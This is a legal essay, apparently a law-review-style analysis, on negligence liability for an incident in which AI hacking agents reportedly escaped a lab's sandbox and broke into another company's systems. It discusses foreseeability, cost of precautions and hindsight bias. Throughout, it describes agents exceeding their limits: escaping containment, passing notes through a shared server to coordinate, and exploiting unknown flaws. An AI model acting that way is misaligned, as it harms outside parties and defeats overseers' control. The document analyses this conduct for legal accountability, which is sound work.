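Five years later, in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty*, the owners of two ships damaged by the same fire won. This time the trial judge had found that a ship's engineer would have known the oil could catch fire, though only in exceptional circumstances. Lord Reid said that a reasonable person neglects even a small risk only for a "valid reason", such as the considerable expense of removing it. Letting oil pour into a harbour benefited nobody, and stopping it would have cost nothing. OpenAI's testing of its models was useful, but that does not justify every opening in the sandbox, since some may have saved its engineers only a little inconvenience.

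The evidence differed between the two cases partly because of who was suing. The wharf's owner had let its men keep welding near the oil. Under the law at the time, any carelessness of its own would have defeated its claim, so it could hardly argue that everyone knew the oil might burn. Hugging Face would have a milder version of this problem. If it insisted that a break-in by AI agents was easy to foresee in July 2026, OpenAI would have more reason to ask why a company that hosts AI models had left weaknesses in its own systems.

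### How the description decides the answer

In 1952 Clarence Morris, an American torts scholar, observed that courts call an accident unforeseeable when they describe it in detail and foreseeable when they describe it in general terms. Morris found "no authoritative guide" to choosing between the two kinds of description. Witt and Savige illustrate the problem with *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which railway staff helped a man with a parcel onto a moving train. The parcel fell, the fireworks inside it exploded, and a woman at the far end of the platform was hurt. Judge Cardozo described the accident as that peculiar sequence and ruled for the railway. Judge Andrews, dissenting, described it just as accurately in general terms, as a case of careless railway staff and an injured passenger.

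In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole under a tent with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside to explore. The lamp fell into the hole, paraffin vapour exploded, and the younger boy was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason. The House of Lords reversed them because a careful worker would have foreseen that a child might burn himself with a lamp, even though this child was burned in a surprising way. Lord Reid called the lamp "a known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably.

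In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), a factory worker knocked an asbestos cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800°C. Nobody was alarmed, and two men went closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned the people nearby, including Doughty. Later experiments showed that the cover gave off water at that temperature, which turned to steam. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than 20 years without anyone discovering this. Doughty's lawyer argued that a splash was foreseeable and that the eruption was only a more dramatic splash. The Court of Appeal held that the eruption was an entirely different danger, and Doughty lost.

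Lord Pearce, who sat in both cases, called the accident in *Hughes* "but a variant of the foreseeable", but in *Doughty* he thought it "quite unrealistic" to treat the eruption as a variant of splashing. The best way to reconcile the decisions is to look at what people knew about the thing that did the damage. Everyone knew that a paraffin lamp could burn a child, but nobody knew that the cover could make the bath erupt. *Doughty* is also the weaker precedent, since the digest *Doughty v Turner Ltd* records that the Privy Council doubted it in 2004.

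An agent with orders to hack is more like the lamp. The lab knows the agent is dangerous, which is why it is in a sandbox. To rely on *Doughty*, OpenAI would have to point to something like the cover, which everyone had good reason to trust and which had a property nobody suspected. The flaw in its containment software is the obvious candidate, but that argument is difficult because OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws.

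American courts that follow the Restatement (Third) apply section 29, which limits liability to physical harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. Zipursky gives the standard example of a father who hands his child a loaded gun, which the child drops on somebody's foot. The drop was quite foreseeable, but the father was careless because the gun might go off, so he is not liable for the injury. To apply the test, a judge identifies the possible harms that a jury could treat as reasons for calling the conduct careless, then checks whether the claimant's harm is among them.

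The test helps because it ties the description of the harm to a particular act of carelessness. Witt and Savige object that someone still has to describe the risk. They trace the idea to *Gorris v Scott* (1874), in which a shipowner had ignored a rule that animals must travel in pens, and the sea washed a customer's sheep overboard. The customer lost because the rule was meant to prevent disease. If the judges had described its purpose as getting animals safely to port, the customer might have won. According to the Restatement's own commentary, no formula fixes the right level of generality, and hard cases depend on the jury's common sense.

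### One escape, described three ways

Imagine that a lab sets 500 agents to work on hacking tasks. It means each of them to work alone, and the only outside machine they can reach is a server that supplies software packages. One agent discovers that it can leave notes in the server's temporary storage. Others read the notes, and together they exploit a flaw that no human knew about, reach the internet and wreck a university's file server. A lawyer could truthfully describe this in three ways:

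- A model affects an outside system.
- A model exploits an unknown software flaw.
- These agents cooperate by leaving notes on this server.

If the event is described only as a model affecting an outside system, the lab could plainly foresee it, because it built the sandbox expecting that a model without one might do so. This description is fair to the university, which lost its files however the agents got out. It also fits *Hughes*, where the judges cared about burns and not about how the paraffin ignited. But it makes every escape foreseeable, including one that no reasonable precaution would have stopped. Lord Justice Diplock made this objection in *Doughty*, saying that if any explosion made the factory liable, the owners could use their furnace only "at their peril", which amounts to strict liability. The description is also too broad about harm, since it covers an agent that merely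 slows down a public website by downloading too many files.

Exploiting an unknown flaw is harder to foresee in one sense, because nobody can name the flaw in advance. The lab would say that its engineers had checked the server and found nothing wrong. But software predictably has some flaws. In April 2026, as Ramakrishnan notes, Anthropic announced that one of its models had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. After that, a lab had little excuse for relying on one piece of software to hold agents with similar skills. Describing the risk as some flaw, rather than a particular one, also suits the way engineers choose precautions, because they can put a second barrier behind software whose flaws they have not found. The weakness of this description is that, after any escape, a claimant can say the lab should have expected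 one more flaw. The jury would therefore have to consider how likely these agents were to find one in this kind of software.

If the lab had to foresee that these agents would cooperate by this route, it would probably win, because nobody may ever have seen agents pass notes through such a server. Requiring that much detail is reasonable when the claimant's complaint is equally detailed. For example, if the university argues that the lab should have wiped the temporary storage every hour, it has to explain why a careful lab would have thought of that. As a general test, though, requiring such detail would excuse almost everyone, because no accident is foreseeable in every detail. It would also favour the labs with the most capable models, whose escapes are likely to be the most ingenious. In *Hughes*, the House of Lords refused to require foresight of the "precise concatenation of circumstances"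 that led to the boy's burns.

A court can use one description for scope of liability and another for breach. For scope of liability, the first description is close to right, once the court narrows "affects" to "breaks into or damages". For breach, the second usually works best because it is specific enough to suggest a precaution, but general enough that a lab cannot defeat the claim just by listing the odd details of the escape.

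The university's choice of complaint can still weaken its case. If it complained only that the lab had let its agents communicate, the lab could reply that it had wanted them apart so that they would not share answers. On that account, the danger of letting them communicate was a spoiled test, and the break-in would be like the gun landing on a foot. The university would answer that agents working together are also more likely to get out. The lab's internal documents about why it wanted the agents kept apart would matter a great deal. OpenAI also meant its agents to work alone in July, so it could try the same argument.

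*When AI goes rogue*, by the law firm BTO, reports that people described the July incident as "unprecedented" because no human had directly instructed the attack. A lack of precedent is a weak defence on its own. The Post Office had a duty to guard its open manhole even if no child had been burned in one before, though an earlier accident would have made the injured boy's case easier to prove.

### The agents' own choices

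In older cases, someone who carelessly made harm possible was usually not liable if another person freely and deliberately caused it. Lawyers said the deliberate act broke the chain of causation. OpenAI could try to argue that its agents' choices also broke the chain.

A lab's argument that its agents' own actions excuse it from liability would probably fail in a court that follows the Restatement (Third). Section 34 applies the rule in section 29 to later acts and natural forces, so a defendant remains liable if the harm came from the risks that made its conduct careless. Section 19 adds that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably gives someone else the chance to misbehave. Neither section mentions AI, and a model is not a person, but the reasoning carries over easily. If the lab was careless to give hacking agents a route to the internet because they might take it, it can't be excused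 on the ground that they did.

The House of Lords considered a human version of this problem in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Seven boys from a borstal, an institution for young offenders, were staying on an island in Poole Harbour with three officers. While the officers slept, the boys took a yacht and damaged another. The boys had chosen to commit crimes, but the Lords held that the officers could owe a duty to the damaged yacht's owner, because supervising the boys was their job and an escape by boat was an obvious danger. Lord Diplock would have limited the duty to people with property near the place of escape. That limit made sense on an island, but an AI agent on the internet can reach a server on another continent as easily as one nearby.

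In *Hughes*, too, the boys had chosen to explore the tent. Lord Guest agreed with a Scottish judge that the Post Office could not escape liability by saying it had not foreseen everything that might occur to "the childish mind". A lab gives its agent a goal and the means to pursue it, so it has even less reason to be surprised when the agent tries unexpected ways of passing a test.

A defendant can remain liable even when other people's carelessness contributed to the harm. Witt and Savige retell the *Kinsman Transit* case, which began one night in January 1959 when ice and a strong current tore a badly moored cargo ship loose on the Buffalo River. It hit a second ship, whose watchman had gone to watch television. Both ships then crashed into a drawbridge that nobody had raised because the operator had left early for a tavern. The wreck dammed the river and flooded property for miles upstream.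 Judge Henry Friendly held the first ship's owner liable to the owners of the flooded property. He found it enough that people with property along the river were foreseeable victims of a badly moored ship, and did not require the whole sequence to be foreseeable.

Witt and Savige argue that foreseeability survives in the law because courts use simplifying conventions to settle recurring situations. A sensible convention for escaped AI agents would treat the owner of any system they break into as a foreseeable victim, but no court has adopted it.

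OpenAI would have a better argument if a human had intervened unexpectedly, for example by planting instructions on a web page that turned the agents against Hugging Face. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to hold that a third party's misuse ends the defendant's liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. In states that follow the Restatement (Third), a jury would often decide whether the misuse was foreseeable. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Bar Owners Take One on the Chin* describes an Iowa case in which a customer sued a bar over harm done by a third party. The state's Supreme Court let the jury decide whether the bar should have foreseen the harm.

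*Proximate Cause Decoded* (2002) suggests another exception, for someone who is responsible for protecting the victim, sees the danger and does nothing. In an extreme case it may make sense to hold that person solely liable, especially if the first wrongdoer was trying hard to be careful. Nothing like this has emerged about July, but if a security contractor had watched the agents inside Hugging Face for two days and told nobody, OpenAI could reasonably argue that the contractor should pay for some of the damage.

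### Published warnings and the cost of candour

AI companies have published many warnings about what their models might do. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect these warnings, and those of outside experts, to help claimants prove that serious misuse was foreseeable. The warnings should also help prove that escapes were foreseeable. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the July attack was foreseeable.

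How much a warning proves depends on how specific it is. A lab's statement that future models may act against their developers' wishes is evidence that the lab knew why it needed containment, which few labs would deny, but it is weak evidence that a particular model was likely to escape a particular sandbox. A report that an earlier version of the model had tried to open connections outside its test would be much stronger evidence. The date also matters, because a warning about models five years away may describe what Lord Reid called a "mere possibility" when the lab published it and a "real risk" by the time of the test.

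Even a specific warning shows that a lab foresaw a danger, not that it was careless. A lab that predicted a danger and took sensible precautions has a better defence than one that never thought about it. But a jury may mistake foresight for carelessness, because a claimant's lawyer can easily read out the company's own prediction and then describe the accident, while the company will find it much harder to explain why its precautions had seemed adequate.

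Publishing less, as a cautious lawyer might advise, would not help a lab much when the danger is well known. The standard is what a reasonable lab would have foreseen, so the claimant can rely on warnings from competitors and academics.

A lab benefits much more from not looking for a danger when nobody else could have discovered it. Suppose a lab's researchers find that agents can pass notes through a shared server, and write a memo about it. If the lab does nothing and the agents later escape that way, the memo may be the best evidence against it. If the lab had never run the experiment, there would be no memo, and the claimant would have to show that a reasonable lab would have run it. That is difficult when nobody outside the company knows what the experiment would have found. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect of liability, because society depends heavily on developers to discover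 the new and poorly understood risks of their models.

Courts could reduce the penalty for candour in two ways. Judges could tell jurors that a general warning is not an admission that the lab's precautions were inadequate. They could also rely more on the principle that reasonable care sometimes includes finding out about a risk, so that a lab could not escape liability by declining to look. The second approach would work only if a claimant could persuade a jury that the experiment the lab didn't run was an obvious one. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to the liability rules would be enough, and wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to ensure that labs investigate these risks properly.

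## Reasonable precautions: cost, risk and industry practice

Once a jury accepts that a careful lab would have foreseen an escape, it must decide what precautions the defendant should have taken. A lab can eliminate the risk only by not running the test, so the parties usually argue about whether one more precaution was worth taking. American courts weigh the burden of the precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. They also consider what other companies in the same business do.

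### The Hand formula

The best-known statement of this test comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeal about a barge in New York harbour. In January 1944 men from a tug retied a row of barges carelessly, and six drifted away. One, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the bottom of the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the bargee, the man who looked after the barge, had gone ashore the evening before. The barge sank with its cargo of flour, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether leaving it unattended was careless, which would reduce what its owner could recover.

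Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than the expected harm, P multiplied by L. Lawyers call this the Hand formula, though Hand put no numbers into it. He reasoned that tugs were constantly moving barges in a crowded wartime harbour, so somebody was quite likely to do it badly. He therefore thought it fair to expect a bargee aboard during working hours. But he also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so he left open whether one had to be there at night.

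The bargee's job was much like monitoring in a containment system. He could have called for help before the *Anna C* sank, though he could not have stopped her from breaking loose. Hand held that mooring a barge properly does not always excuse leaving it unattended. By the same reasoning, a lab with a well-built sandbox could still be careless if nobody was ready to respond to an alert.

Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) puts the formula into words (quoted in full in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, part of an online law casebook). It lists three "primary factors" in deciding whether someone took reasonable care: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would reduce the risk. The word "primary" leaves room for other factors, and the section contains no instruction for jurors to multiply the three.

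### What one more precaution is worth

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) describes the formula as a test of "untaken precautions", which a judge or jury must assess on what the defendant should have known before the accident. The claimant names something the defendant could have done, and the judge or jury compares the cost of that step with the harm it would have been expected to prevent. A lab cannot defeat the claim just by pointing to its total spending on safety. A lab that spent $20 million on containment could still be negligent if it left out a $10,000 alarm that would probably have stopped the break-in.

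In a hypothetical case, a lab plans a hacking test with a 2 per cent chance of a containment failure that would cost other people $200 million. Stronger isolation would cost $5 million, including the cost of delay, and would cut the chance of failure to 0.5 per cent. That 1.5-point reduction would lower the expected loss by $3 million, which is less than the isolation costs, so the formula does not require it. To break even, the isolation would have to cut the chance of failure by 2.5 percentage points, which is impossible because the chance is only 2 per cent to begin with.

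Suppose the lab could also pay an engineer $200,000 to stay on call throughout the test and stop any agent that started probing the sandbox. This would reduce the remaining chance of failure by 15 per cent.

| Added precaution | Cost | Chance of failure before | Chance after | Expected saving | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation | $5 million | 2% | 0.5% | $3 million | No |
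| Engineer on call, existing isolation | $200,000 | 2% | 1.7% | $600,000 | Yes |
| Engineer on call, stronger isolation | $200,000 | 0.5% | 0.425% | $150,000 | No |

The engineer is worth paying for only if the lab has not already bought the stronger isolation. Because each precaution makes the others less valuable, a court cannot list good precautions and blame a lab for every one it lacked. Precautions can also limit the damage from a failure without making it less likely, as the bargee would have done. With a 2 per cent chance of failure, an alarm that cut the loss from $200 million to $100 million would save an expected $2 million.

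The claimant needs to find only one omitted precaution that was worth its cost. After an escape, the claimant knows which route the agents took and can look for an inexpensive measure that would have blocked it. To be fair to the lab, the jury has to judge whether that measure would have seemed worth its cost before the escape, when the agents might have taken many other routes.

Much of the commentary on the events of July skips this comparison. An article on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' commentary, argues that OpenAI's conduct "begins to look like" a failure of reasonable care, because it chose to disable safety filters and run hacking models in an environment that turned out to be inadequately contained. But the inadequacy became clear only afterwards. A claimant would still have to identify an additional measure that OpenAI should have taken and show that it was worth the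 cost and delay.

### Unknown chances, extreme losses and other people's benefits

In a real case, nobody would know that the chance of failure was 2 per cent. If the stronger isolation always removed three-quarters of the risk, it would be worth $5 million once the starting chance rose above about 3.3 per cent. Under the formula, a lab that expected one failure in 25 tests would be negligent without the stronger isolation, while a lab that expected one in 50 would not, but no lab has run enough comparable tests to tell those rates apart.

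Judges who like the formula have had the same trouble with it. *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'* (Wright, 2003) found that Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, two federal appeal judges who had endorsed the formula, had never managed to use it to decide whether someone was negligent. In *Rodi Yachts, Incorporated v. National Marine, Incorporated* (Posner, 1993), another barge had broken loose, from a dock near Chicago. Posner wrote that the critical issue was what it would have cost the barge's owner and the dock's operator to prevent the accident. He then sent the case back to the trial judge, who had not established why the ropes broke.

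Uncertainty about the risk matters less when a precaution is cheap. In the invented example, paying $200,000 for an engineer on call is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above about one in 150. A jury unsure whether the chance was 1 per cent or 5 per cent could still find the lab careless for not hiring one. Claimants therefore do best to complain that the lab omitted cheap precautions, such as giving someone the job of reading an alert. The lab's own estimate of the risk would not protect it merely because it was sincere. In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that even if a defendant had honestly tried to judge what a prudent person would do, a court would tell the jury that the question was whether they thought his conduct was prudent.

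Extreme losses cause a different problem. The formula treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million the same as a one in 100,000 chance of losing $100 billion, because both have an expected cost of $1 million. Markovits, in *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence*, objects that the formula counts only the average loss and ignores how widely the possible losses vary. People who cannot easily insure against a disaster are worse off for being exposed to it, even if it never happens. Because the formula leaves out this harm, applying it excuses some defendants who omitted precautions that were worth their cost.

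A small chance of disaster can also dominate the calculation. If the hypothetical test also had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe, the expected harm would rise by $20 million, and the stronger isolation would clearly be worth its cost. If the chance were one in 10 million, the expected harm would rise by only $20,000. Expert witnesses could defend either probability. Even if the jury accepted the higher one, the limit on scope of liability might prevent a company that had lost only some private code from relying on it.

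The formula is also unclear about benefits to outsiders. Negligence law can count the benefits to outsiders that Ramakrishnan emphasises, and a lab would say that its tests make released models safer for everyone. But stronger isolation would only postpone the test, so the lab could count only the benefits lost through the delay. The lab's private costs can also overstate the cost to society. Suppose $3 million of the $5 million were sales lost to a competitor during the delay. Customers would still get a similar service, so an economist would put the cost to society closer to $2 million, and the precaution would be worth taking. Courts have no settled way of separating these costs, and a lab has an incentive to present them as one figure.

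### Whether reasonable care is a calculation

Some scholars think that comparing cost with risk misunderstands what it means to be careful. Simons (2008) writes that the proper role of cost-benefit analysis in negligence draws "groans of exasperation" from both sides. Many economists think it obvious that people should minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. Their opponents reply that reasonable people do not expose others to danger merely because safety would cost slightly more than the expected harm. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* lists several standard criticisms of the formula, including that it puts a price on life and ignores the rights of people who never agreed to the risk.

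The point about consent is especially strong in a containment case. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran its test. In the invented example, the lab may save $5 million by exposing strangers to $3 million of additional expected harm. If containment then fails, the strangers bear the loss while the lab keeps its savings.

Juries sometimes seem to share this discomfort. The article describes Ford's defence of the Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could explode in a crash. By Ford's figures, an $11 part would have cost $137 million across all its cars and saved only $49.5 million, but the jury found against the company. Later scholars have doubted that the jury saw those figures, which weakens the verdict as evidence against the formula.

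*Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?* (2015) defends the formula against Zipursky, who would remove it from negligence law. It argues that the formula is separate from the economic theory scholars later attached to it. A sensible person deciding whether to take more care would consider how likely the harm was, how bad it would be and how hard it would be to avoid. A court can consider these factors without having to minimise total costs or measure a broken leg and a delayed product in the same units. Hand himself explicitly denied that such things could be measured that way.

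*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* gives a moral reason for the comparison. If Sam will not pay for scaffolding that costs less than the expected damage to Susan's shed, he is treating his own interests as more important than hers. When many people are involved, the article would compare individuals before totals, starting with the person who would bear the highest cost of the precaution and the person with the greatest expected loss. It cites a claim against the cigarette-lighter maker Scripto, in which childproofing would have cost each buyer a few cents and could have prevented a family's fire.

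This approach could change the result of the invented example. If the $5 million were split among thousands of shareholders, each would lose little, while a single victim might face a ruinous loss. The argument is persuasive if the victims are hospital patients, but less so if the victim is another technology company, whose losses also fall on its investors.

English law partly supports the critics. In the cases about the cricket ball and the harbour fire, Lord Reid accepted expense as a reason for ignoring a risk only if the risk was small. A lab that knowingly ran a 2 per cent chance of doing $200 million of damage would struggle to call that risk small. The formula is most useful for showing that a cheap precaution was worth taking. In a close case, it makes a judgement about how much risk a lab may impose on strangers look more precise than it is.

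### What other companies do

Jurors who distrust such estimates can look at custom, which is what others in the industry ordinarily do. If most companies take a precaution, it is evidently practical, and a defendant could have learned of it from them. Custom also reflects the experience of many people who had to pay for the precautions they chose.

The 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper* shows the limits of this evidence. Whitney reprints the main parts of Hand's opinion under the same title. In March 1928 two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had predicted worsening weather, and four other tows had taken shelter. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their only radios, which belonged to the crew, did not work. Only one tug company on the coast supplied its boats with radios, so the tugs' owner had done what most of its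 competitors did.

Hand held the tugs responsible anyway. A reliable radio cost little and gave the barges a great deal of protection. Common practice is usually prudent, he wrote, but a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new device, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". His decision did not depend on that principle, because some tugs already had radios and he could simply conclude that their owners were right and "the others too slack".

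Section 13 of the Restatement (Third) keeps this rule. As H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence* explains, following custom is evidence of care, but a jury may still find negligence. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A lab with weaker containment than its competitors would therefore find a negligence claim hard to defend, while having the same containment would help a lab but would not be a complete defence.

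Courts have traditionally deferred more to custom in medical cases than in other negligence cases. Professional custom set the standard, so a doctor who did what competent colleagues did was not negligent. That deference is weakening. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* reports that in 2024 the American Law Institute adopted a "reasonable physician" standard, which custom informs but does not determine. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* adds that juries may now sometimes override customary practice that falls short of contemporary standards.

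AI engineers are unlikely to get even the older form of deference. Hackett's *A Review of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin* describes a decision that computer consultants were not professionals for the purposes of malpractice law, because the state did not license them and no enforceable code of ethics bound them. The people who build sandboxes for AI labs also have no state license or enforceable code of ethics.

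Custom is also weak evidence in this industry because there are so few companies. A practice shared by four or five labs may be only a few months old and, unlike one shared by thousands of hospitals, may not have survived many failures. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices can weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful. Kierans and colleagues describe the labs' testing procedures as highly opaque, so an outsider may struggle to prove what the custom is. If every lab tested hacking agents on machines with some route to the internet, the reason might be that full isolation was impractical, but it might equally be that all of them were in a hurry.

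A claimant could get round this by comparing the lab with security researchers, who have handled live computer viruses for decades and have well-developed habits for keeping them off other people's networks. A lab would reply that a virus does not invent new ways out, and that an AI agent needs more outside software to do its work. This explains why a lab might allow some connections that virus researchers would forbid, but an agent that can invent new ways out also seems to call for more caution than a virus.

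### A lab's own policy and a rival's better precaution

Leading labs publish policies on how they will handle dangerous models, and a claimant will read them closely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how much harm they could do. The 2025 version requires safeguards even during development for models at the highest level, "critical". Fortune (2026) quoted a lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group, who thought one of the July models appeared to have reached that level for hacking. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, agreed, citing the model's combination of several previously unknown software flaws over a weekend. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the models.

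American courts generally admit a company's internal rules as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard. Otherwise a company with unusually strict rules would face liability for falling slightly short of them, while a company with no rules would be safe. A lab's policy is still useful evidence because it suggests that the lab once thought a precaution practical and worth its cost. If a lab's rules required an engineer on call during every hacking test, and the lab went without one to save time during the test in which containment failed, it would have to explain why the precaution was no longer worth taking.

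Johnson's argument has a weakness as evidence of breach, because it relies on what the model did during the attack, which OpenAI did not know when it designed the test. A claimant would need either earlier results suggesting that the model was at or near the critical level, or proof that a careful lab would have assumed it was until the test showed otherwise. The second argument is reasonable for a test meant to find out how dangerous a model is.

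A competitor's better precaution can count for more than average industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper*, one company's use of radios helped to show that the other owners had been too slow to adopt them. But radios were cheap and on sale to anyone, while a lab may keep its containment methods secret. A claimant would have to show that the defendant knew of the rival's method or could have worked it out, and that the method suited the same kind of test. For example, a lab that cut its agents off from all outside software might be safer only because it was measuring less.

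Pointing to a competitor's worse precautions helps a lab much less in court. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A court could accept that as a business policy and still hold OpenAI to the standard of reasonable care.

### What experts are expected to know

Section 12 of the Restatement (Third) requires a jury deciding whether someone acted with reasonable care to take into account any skill and knowledge that person has beyond what most people have. Hackett discusses the rule through *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015), in which a lorry and a car collided at a junction in Wisconsin. The trial judge told the jury to consider the care that a reasonable driver trained to drive such a lorry would take. The jury found the lorry driver 65 per cent at fault, and the state's Supreme Court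 upheld the verdict.

The court said this did not raise the standard of care, because everyone owes reasonable care and a reasonable person uses what they know. Hackett thinks that in practice it seems to hold lorry drivers to a higher standard. Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the result but not the instruction, and would have limited the rule to settings where only people with special skills work, such as medicine. Lorry drivers share the roads with ordinary motorists. A frontier lab's hacking test would meet even that narrower condition.

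For a lab, the most important special knowledge is what it knows about its own models. If early results show that a new model is far better at hacking than anything its competitors have, the lab cannot rely on the containment those competitors use for weaker models. What the industry generally knows also matters. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote after the attack that it was an "open secret" among AI developers that they had long expected such an incident. If that is right, a lab could not plausibly claim to be an ordinary company surprised by a new technology. But the remark, like the companies' own general warnings, is weak evidence about this particular sandbox.

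In *Rodi Yachts*, the dock's operator received only about one barge a year and employed nobody who could check a barge's ropes. The barge sat there for almost five days without an inspection before it broke loose. Posner wrote that failing to equip oneself to prevent an injury is no defence, and compared the operator to a car park that hires an attendant who cannot drive. By the same reasoning, a lab with a small security team would have no defence in arguing that nobody on duty could interpret an alert, however brilliant its researchers were.

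### Published guidance on containment

Written guidance can help a jury when industry custom is too new to be much use. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, already have some legal force in the United States because courts consider what was reasonable as well as what was usual. A lab that ignored such a document would have to explain why, even though no law required compliance. Legislatures can give guidance more force by writing it into a statute.

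By July 2026, official bodies had published some advice on sandboxes. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute released a set of tools for testing agents. It includes a scheme for deciding separately how far to isolate the agent's tools, the machine that runs them and the network. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, also from 2025, lists sandboxes among the protections against a model that tries to copy itself out of a company's systems. Both support the view that a careful lab would not rely only on instructions to the model.

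The July attack prompted more specific advice. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh 2026), the computer engineer Daniel Alabi said that OpenAI had mistakenly relied on one assessment of the model's intent, made at the start of the test. An agent can acquire new abilities and create new risks during a long task. After each such change, Alabi would have the lab reassess what the agent can do, which tools it may use and whether it should continue. For a test with tens of thousands of agents, much of that reassessment would have to be automated, and a court would need evidence of what the automation would have cost in July.

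A jury cannot work out from guidance this general how many barriers a sandbox needs or how quickly somebody must read an alert. Each side would call experts on those details, and Hugging Face would have little trouble finding some to support its case. *The five-day gap* reports that security specialists almost unanimously criticised OpenAI's containment, with one calling it "a massive control failure", but also notes that they were judging in hindsight. Their evidence would be more convincing if they had recommended the same precautions before July or already used them in their own work.

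## How knowing the outcome affects jurors and judges

Judges and jurors in a lawsuit over the escape would have the same hindsight as the security specialists who criticised OpenAI's containment, but the law would require them to set it aside. Psychologists have studied for fifty years whether people can do this, and have found that most manage it only partly. Judges have done better in some experiments, but the tasks were not much like deciding a negligence claim.

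### Misjudging the risk and misjudging the decision

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, because one knows it happened. Baruch Fischhoff, who first demonstrated it experimentally in 1975, called it "creeping determinism" because past events come to seem inevitable. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes three errors, any of which the bias can involve: misremembering what one predicted, thinking the event was objectively likely, and overrating one's own ability to have foreseen it. Jurors made no prediction before the escape, so false memories matter little in court. But jurors may still think the escape was likely and that any sensible person would have expected it.

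Roese and Vohs trace the bias partly to how people make sense of events. People recall the facts that fit the outcome and build a story from them. The story then comes easily to mind, and they mistake that ease for a sign that the outcome was probable. People also like to think the world is orderly and predictable.

Outcome bias, which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described in 1988, is judging a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the estimate of its risk hasn't changed. Suppose two labs run the same hacking test in identical sandboxes, and only one lab's agents get out. A juror who concludes from the escape that this lab was running a bigger risk shows hindsight bias. The juror shows outcome bias if they accept that both labs ran a 2 per cent risk but call only the unlucky one careless.

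In a negligence case, hindsight bias distorts the juror's estimate of how likely the harm was, which is P in the Hand formula. It can also make the harm look more foreseeable when the jury considers scope of liability. In the earlier example, stronger isolation was worth buying only if the chance of failure was above about 3.3 per cent. If hindsight raised a juror's estimate from 2 to 4 per cent, the juror would find the lab negligent even after applying the formula correctly. Outcome bias affects the next step, when the juror decides whether the lab's choice was reasonable given the risk. Better evidence about the risk might correct hindsight bias but would do little about outcome bias.

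Relying on the outcome is not always an error. Wittlin (2016) argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. Experimenters try to rule this out by describing the same decision to every participant and changing only what participants know about the result.

### Experiments with lay people

Kamin and Rachlinski based an experiment on the drawbridge in the *Kinsman* case. Each of 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording with slides. Twenty-five of them heard a city committee discuss whether to pay an operator to watch a new drawbridge through the winter, when the river was usually frozen and no boats used it. The operator could raise the bridge if ice or a loose boat threatened to dam the river. The other 51 heard a trial held after the city had not hired the operator, a barge had jammed under the bridge, and the resulting flood had damaged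 a bakery.

Both groups heard the same six witnesses give nearly the same evidence. An operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. The instructions therefore required the committee group to hire the operator, and the trial group to hold the city liable, if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent.

Six of the 25 people in the committee group (24 per cent) would have hired the operator. Of the 26 who heard an ordinary trial, 15 (57.7 per cent) held the city liable for not hiring one. The remaining 25 heard the same trial, but the judge and the city's lawyer tried to correct for hindsight. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently, and the lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had come. Fourteen of them (56.0 per cent) still held the city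 liable.

People in the trial groups, who knew about the flood, gave significantly higher estimates of its probability than the committee group, but the difference was modest. Kamin and Rachlinski report that those who favoured having the operator put the chance at an average of 15.85 per cent in the committee group and 17.78 per cent in the trial groups, while those who did not put it at 7.03 and 6.53 per cent. Combined, these figures give an overall average of about 9 per cent for the committee group and 13 per cent for the trial groups. This four-point difference went with very different verdicts because the legal threshold lay between the two averages, so hindsight bias matters most when a precaution was a close call.

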